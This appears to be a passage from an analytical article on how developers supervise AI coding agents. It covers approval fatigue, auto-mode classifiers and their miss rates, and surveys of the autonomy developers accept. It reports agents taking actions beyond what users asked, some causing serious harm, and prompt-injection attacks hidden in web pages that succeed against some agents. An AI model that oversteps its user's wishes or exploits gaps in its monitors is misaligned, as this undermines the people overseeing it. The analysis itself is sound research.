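New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, Blockchain News reported. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.

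These two trends are consistent if developers change how they supervise. A developer who approves each step can reject a bad one before it happens and so has little need to interrupt, while one who lets the agent run has to step in after it has started doing something wrong. But interruption counts don't include the mistakes that developers missed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder jobs.

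The longest turns also grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. The Decoder links it to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and continual product improvements. Because the figure reflects extreme use, it is a poor guide to the length of an ordinary turn.

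Anthropic points out that Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the product to suit a preference they already had. Pilots of Kirlik's simulated helicopter had to make an effort to use its automation, whereas a Claude Code user in Manual mode has to make an effort to avoid automation. Now that auto mode is the default, the same measurement would probably be much higher for new users, whether or not they trusted the agent more.

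The comparison by experience has another weakness. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so a user would have needed about five sessions every day to reach 750 sessions. People who disliked the agent would have given up long before then, so the average could rise even if nobody changed their habits.

Anthropic sells the product it studied, and it concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without Anthropic's records. The records show when a developer clicked or interrupted, but not whether the developer had read the command or whether the code caused problems months later. Still, no outside researcher has comparable data, and Anthropic itself reported the caveat about the default.

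### What a 97% approval rate shows

When an agent asks for approval too often, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Pik (2026), writing on a security company's blog, took an earlier figure of 93% to mean that developers approve prompts without reading them.

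The approval rate cannot show whether developers are paying attention to the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive developer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Users reject far more than one in a thousand, probably often because the agent is doing something unwanted but harmless.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence of fatigue. Through a research company, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

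The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the human and automatic checks together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Less frequent prompts would not have solved the problem, because even early in a session testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer whose company's database is at stake may read commands more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for its new default. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier, so real developers could catch several times as many as the testers did and still catch fewer than the classifier.

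Anthropic's evidence from real work is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic advises developers to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm was possible. The evidence is also weaker because an AI model graded the harm.

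Automatic review also makes mistakes. In an earlier test described by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the classifier missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

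Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could lead agents into harmful actions. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effect. For an OpenAI model in Codex, the success rate was 19% with full access and 6% with automatic review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may account for only part of that difference.

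Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Rejecting a plan may just mean that the developer wants to refine it, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. But a developer can see from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve, which is often unclear from a single command. A developer who approves a plan and later reviews the finished change makes two decisions, each with more context than any of the nine prompts in the bug fix provided.

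### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic's studies show how people use the controls they have. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) instead asked how much autonomy developers would accept from AI in different kinds of work. They invited 8,000 Microsoft developers, received 1,193 responses, and kept 448 after removing those that were incomplete, careless or uninformative.

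The developers described, in their own words, where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models rated each of the 1,535 answers about particular tasks by the highest level of automation the developer would accept on Endsley and Kiris's five-level scale, and the majority rating was used. Two researchers checked a sample and largely agreed with the models. Level 1 means no AI. The AI only makes suggestions at level 2, needs approval for its work at level 3, acts unless vetoed at level 4 and is fully automated at level 5.

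About 74% of the answers were at level 3 or below, 10% were at level 4 (automation with a veto), and 16% were at level 5 (full automation). Surprisingly, level 5 was more common than level 4. One possible reason is that a short answer such as "AI handles it" sounds like level 5 even if the developer would expect to be able to stop the AI. The questions were also about hopes for the next few years, so developers may have described more automation than they would allow today.

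The odds of accepting a higher level depended heavily on the kind of work. The last column shows these odds relative to development work such as coding and fixing bugs.

| Kind of work | Typical level accepted | Odds compared with development |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, code review and security | 3 | 1.67 |
| Development | 3 | 1 |
| Infrastructure and operations | 3 | 0.79 (not significant) |
| Design and planning | 2 | 0.42 |
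| Learning, documentation, communication and mentoring | 2 | 0.33 |

Choudhuri and colleagues also tested four ways developers might see a task: how valuable it seemed, how much they identified with it, how accountable they felt for the result and how demanding it was. Only identification predicted the overall level of autonomy they accepted, which was lower the more they saw a task as part of who they were. Developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy, as did those with more tolerance for risk. Years of programming and enthusiasm for technology made no clear difference.

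Developers who felt more accountable were less likely to move from level 2 to level 3, where the AI starts doing the work. Developers who identified more with the task were less willing to move from level 3 to level 4, where approval becomes optional, while those with a more demanding task were more willing. These effects are modest. For a developer with a 26% chance of accepting level 4 or 5, a typical increase in identification lowers that chance to about 21%, and a typical increase in demand raises it to about 30%.

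The link between demand and delegation should worry designers, because developers under pressure may give up approval when they have the least time to notice a mistake. But the survey measured attitudes only once, so it cannot show that pressure causes people to delegate.

The factors the researchers measured, including the kind of work, together explained only about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding lasting differences between individuals to the model raised this to 49%. Two developers doing the same job may want very different settings for reasons the survey did not capture, which makes it hard to choose one default for everybody. The participants all worked for a single company that encourages the use of AI, and developers elsewhere may be more cautious.

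The approval settings available to these developers do not match the distinctions they drew between tasks. Writing a test and redesigning a payment system both consist of editing files and running commands. A developer who accepts level 4 for the test and level 2 for the redesign can set rules by folder if the project keeps the two kinds of work separate. Otherwise, the developer has to change modes by hand between tasks.

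### Five roles for the user

K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington describe autonomy by what is left for the person to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), they propose five roles, in order of increasing autonomy for the agent:

- An operator, in a narrower sense than the usual one in human factors, directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
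- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and the two pass tasks back and forth.
- A consultant answers questions about facts and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets a risky decision or a problem it cannot solve.
- An observer watches the agent work and can stop it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable an agent is. A developer can have a very capable agent consult its user often, or let a weak one run without consulting the user at all.

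Permission settings determine whether an action may happen, but they do little to determine who chooses the goal or settles an unclear request. In the delivery bug, the agent might need to know whether to refund customers who have already paid twice. The developer is a consultant if the agent asks and closer to an observer if it guesses, even though the edits and commands may need the same permissions either way. A wrong guess could cost the shop money even if the agent takes no action that a classifier would flag as dangerous.

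Auto mode affects the role as well as the permissions, because it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. A developer who switches it on to avoid approving commands may also hear less about the agent's assumptions. Claude Code has a separate setting that makes the agent more proactive while keeping the approval prompts. A developer who wants few approval prompts but plenty of questions has to ask for the questions in the request, and the software does not enforce that instruction.
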